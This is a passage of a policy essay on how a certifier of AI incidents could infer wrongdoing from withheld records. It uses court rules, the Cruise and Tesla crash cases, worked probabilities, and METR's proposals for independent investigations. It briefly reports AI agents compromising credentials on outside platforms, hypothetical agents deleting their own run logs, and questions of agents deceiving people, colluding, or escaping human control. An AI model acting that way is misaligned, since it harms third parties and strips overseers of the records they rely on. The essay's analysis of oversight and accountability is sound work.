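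US federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since 2015, applies only if a party should have kept the records for a lawsuit, the party didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But to tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable, or to decide the case against the party, the judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of them, which requires more than gross carelessness.

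The limit is sensible, because a careless company loses helpful records as well as damaging ones. But it would work badly for AI incidents. If an agent deleted the logs of its own run, the developer may not have intended to deprive anyone of evidence, and a court would have little basis for the strongest inference. The court could still treat the loss as a failure to take reasonable steps.

Rule 37(e) also covers only lost records. If a company still has a record and disobeys an order to produce it, a different part of Rule 37 lets the judge treat the disputed facts as proved.

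A private certifier's agreement can set a different rule from the federal courts'. If a party fails to produce a document without a good explanation, international arbitrators commonly have the power to infer that the document would have hurt that party. The US Commerce Department, which must decide many import-duty cases by fixed deadlines, can draw adverse inferences against a company that doesn't cooperate to the best of its ability. The department is closer to a certifier's position than a trial judge is, because it depends on companies' own records and can't wait years.

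If a government enforced the certifier's rulings, the Constitution would limit what the certifier could presume. In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), the Supreme Court allowed a state to presume that a railroad had been negligent when its trains injured someone, but required a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one, and a fair chance for the railroad to rebut the presumption.

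The certifier should also infer only what the missing record could have shown. If a developer withholds its network logs for July 11, a certifier could infer that agents contacted forbidden addresses that day, but the missing logs alone wouldn't justify finding that the model deceived its developer.

### Cruise's incomplete report

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet.

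According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise employees held a videoconference the morning after the crash with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. They summarized the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included the dragging, but that part didn't play. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but left the dragging out of its written report and a later one.

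California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company soon halted driverless operations nationwide.

The fines came much later and were far less serious than the loss of the permits, which took 22 days. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine in California and had offered $75,000. The state's Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September, as Chapman reported in *NHTSA* (2024). In November, Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge of providing a false record and agreed to pay another $500,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million.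 General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 and absorbed what remained of the company. The criminal settlement runs for three years, until November 2027, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

An adverse inference would have added little here, because the full video showed what happened. The regulators needed to compare the company's written account with the original recording and tell one another what they found.

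### Tesla's missing crash file

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while its driver looked for his dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data about it and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the family's lawyers that it didn't have the data. In 2024, an outside expert working for the family recovered the data from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer and found evidence that Tesla had received the file. Tesla then located the file on its own servers. The family's lawyers accused the company of hiding evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the file was there.

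Rule 37(e) would not have supported an adverse inference, because the expert had restored the data, but the jury heard that the data had gone missing. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* puts the punitive damages at $200 million. Nobody can tell how much the dispute over the data influenced that figure.

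A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. In the brief, the Chamber challenges the size of the punitive damages and the legal duty to add safety features, so the appeal may not settle how a company should answer for data it said it didn't have.

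The family waited about five years for the file, and a certifier could not wait that long. When a developer says that a record doesn't exist, the certifier should ask which machine would have created it and where that machine would have sent copies, then have its own engineer examine both. The same check would be needed whether Tesla concealed the file or made an honest error.

### How much a refusal proves

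A refusal to supply evidence is itself evidence, but its strength depends on how often innocent companies refuse. The numbers here are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 100 accused companies, 20 are guilty. The guilty companies refuse access 80 percent of the time, and the innocent ones refuse 30 percent of the time because they fear exposing their trade secrets. This means 16 guilty companies and 24 innocent ones refuse. Since 16 of the 40 companies that refuse are guilty, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 20 percent to 40 percent.

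Now suppose that sound confidentiality rules cut the share of innocent companies that refuse to 5 percent, or four companies. If the guilty companies behave as before, they make up 16 of the 20 refusals, and the chance that a refusing company is guilty rises to 80 percent.

In general, if *p* is the starting chance, *g* the refusal rate of guilty companies and *i* that of innocent ones, the chance after a refusal is

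*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*i*).

| Starting chance | Guilty companies that refuse | Innocent companies that refuse | Chance after a refusal | Chance after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% | 0.4% |

Better protection of secrets therefore makes a developer's refusal to share evidence stronger grounds for suspicion, because the developer loses its best excuse for refusing. Campaigners who suspect a developer may still see confidentiality rules as a concession to it.

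The third row assumes that guilty companies have adapted. Once a refusal looks damning, more of them will let the certifier in and hide the important records instead. A refusal is then weaker evidence of guilt, and cooperation is also less reassuring, so the certifier has to check that the records are complete.

In the last row, the accusation was weak to begin with, and even under good confidentiality rules, a refusal leaves a 75 percent chance that the company is innocent. A certifier should therefore estimate how likely the accusation is to be true, at least as a rough range, before it asks for access. Otherwise it may unconsciously choose an estimate that makes the refusal decisive.

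### Evidence from victims, cloud companies and whistleblowers

A certifier can sometimes rule without the developer's records. Victims are the best source of other evidence because they can usually share their own logs without asking the developer. In the OpenAI case, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its agents had also compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. Those companies may have logs of activity missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

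Cloud companies hold billing and traffic records, but US law generally forbids them from disclosing the contents of a customer's files without consent. The developer should give that consent in the trigger agreement.

Whistleblowers can reveal that a record exists. Kodama and Chen explain that, besides protecting risk staff under SB 53, California protects any employee in the state who reasonably believes their employer has broken a law and reports it to a government agency. This would cover reports of a developer's false statements about catastrophic risk. In the European Union, protection against retaliation became enforceable in August 2026 for staff whose contracts fall under EU law, and the AI Office has an online reporting tool. Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice have also promised not to punish staff for reporting systemic risks to the authorities.

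These protections mostly cover reports to governments. A US federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer's safest route to a private certifier is therefore probably through a lawyer or a regulator.

Outside evidence can also be false. In September 2004, less than two months before an election, CBS News broadcast memos that criticized President George W. Bush's service in the National Guard. CBS had only copies, which came from a critic of Bush, and it apologized 12 days later because it couldn't prove they were authentic. A rival could similarly give a certifier a forged transcript, and a sincere employee could pass on a forgery without knowing it.

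If the developer has been sending fingerprints of its logs to outside witnesses, the certifier can check a leaked transcript against those fingerprints, no matter who leaked it or why. If no fingerprint exists, the certifier should look for a detail in the transcript that the leaker couldn't have known and that another party's log confirms. It should also ask for the surrounding records, because a partisan source can mislead with one genuine page.

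### METR's proposals for independent investigations

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate AI agents after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the deepest investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would work.

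To answer these questions, they would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining without parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes.

The investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model or study its training, so they could work out much of what happened but not much about why.

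METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts. Those facts are enough to rule on the trigger. The full investigation can inform the decision on when to end the pause, since restarting a model safely depends on knowing why it misbehaved.

METR's plan works only if developers let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena, two policy experts quoted by Common Dreams, point out that the only outsiders known to have examined the OpenAI incident had the company's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. That body would be a useful backup for a certifier, but it would also give the government more influence over the findings.

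### Convincing people who cannot see the record

Most people affected by a ruling will never see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on experts' opaque judgment. Cotra, who was one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the method is in dispute, a famous examiner's approval is little reason to trust the result.

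A panel of five examiners would help, with perhaps one from the developer's list, one from its critics' list and three from neutral bodies. All five would see the same files and receive any answer the developer gave to one of them. They would decide by majority, so that no faction could block a ruling.

American election recounts use a similar method. In Minnesota's 2008 US Senate race, representatives of both candidates watched officials recount about 2.9 million ballots by hand and challenged more than 6,000 of them. The campaigns later withdrew most of their challenges, and a state board ruled on the rest in public. The loser fought the result in court for months, but mainly over absentee ballots, because both sides had watched the count.

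A panel needs to publish its dissents, and each dissent should identify the record it relies on by the record's fingerprint. The other examiners can then answer the dissent, and a later reviewer can find the same file. Dissents that everyone expected will persuade few people, but critics will have trouble dismissing a ruling that the trigger wasn't met if their own examiner agrees with it.

Each extra examiner is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

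The panel should also publish a list of what it didn't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR kept the right to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

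The list should also include the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

For the OpenAI inquiry, a list written for a loss-of-control trigger might include these entries:

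| Not seen | Reason | Could it change the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages from before July 6 | OpenAI did not supply them | It could show that control was lost earlier |
| Transcripts from July 19 | Outside the agreed dates | No, but they could show a more serious loss of control |
| The main model | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | No, but tests could show whether the behavior would recur |

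Fingerprints of the records the panel did see, including any in a secret annex, should accompany the list.

### The case against certifying by default

If withholding evidence can set off a pause, an accuser might be able to force one without proving anything. A rival could file accusations until one reached a company with good reasons to refuse to share its evidence. Suppose a developer faces 20 baseless accusations a year and has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing each time. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With the 30 percent refusal rate from the earlier example, a refusal is almost certain.

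The main reply is that an accusation alone should never open an inquiry. If requiring specific initial evidence stopped 18 of the 20 accusations, the chance of a refusal would fall to about 10 percent. Rivals could still fabricate that evidence, but they would risk exposure when the certifier checked it.

The default should also apply only to records that the developer has already agreed to keep and supply, so a company could refuse a request for its unrelated research without triggering it. If the company withheld a listed log, it could end the pause by handing the log over, which would prevent the accuser from prolonging the pause.

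US courts also normally require a party that asks for a preliminary injunction to post security, which covers the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A trigger agreement could require the same of rival companies, but it shouldn't require it of employees or victims, because few of them could afford to cover a developer's losses from a pause.

A default can also damage a company's reputation, so the certifier should announce that it is treating the trigger as met because the developer withheld a named record. It should also state plainly that it hasn't found that the event occurred, although campaigners will sometimes leave this out when they quote the announcement.

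The developer's strongest complaint is about records that a government forbids it to release. It would be unfair to treat obeying the law as evidence of guilt, but classifying a model's logs does not make the model any less dangerous. The fairest response seems to be a 30-day limit on the model without any finding against the company, even though this will sometimes stop a harmless model.
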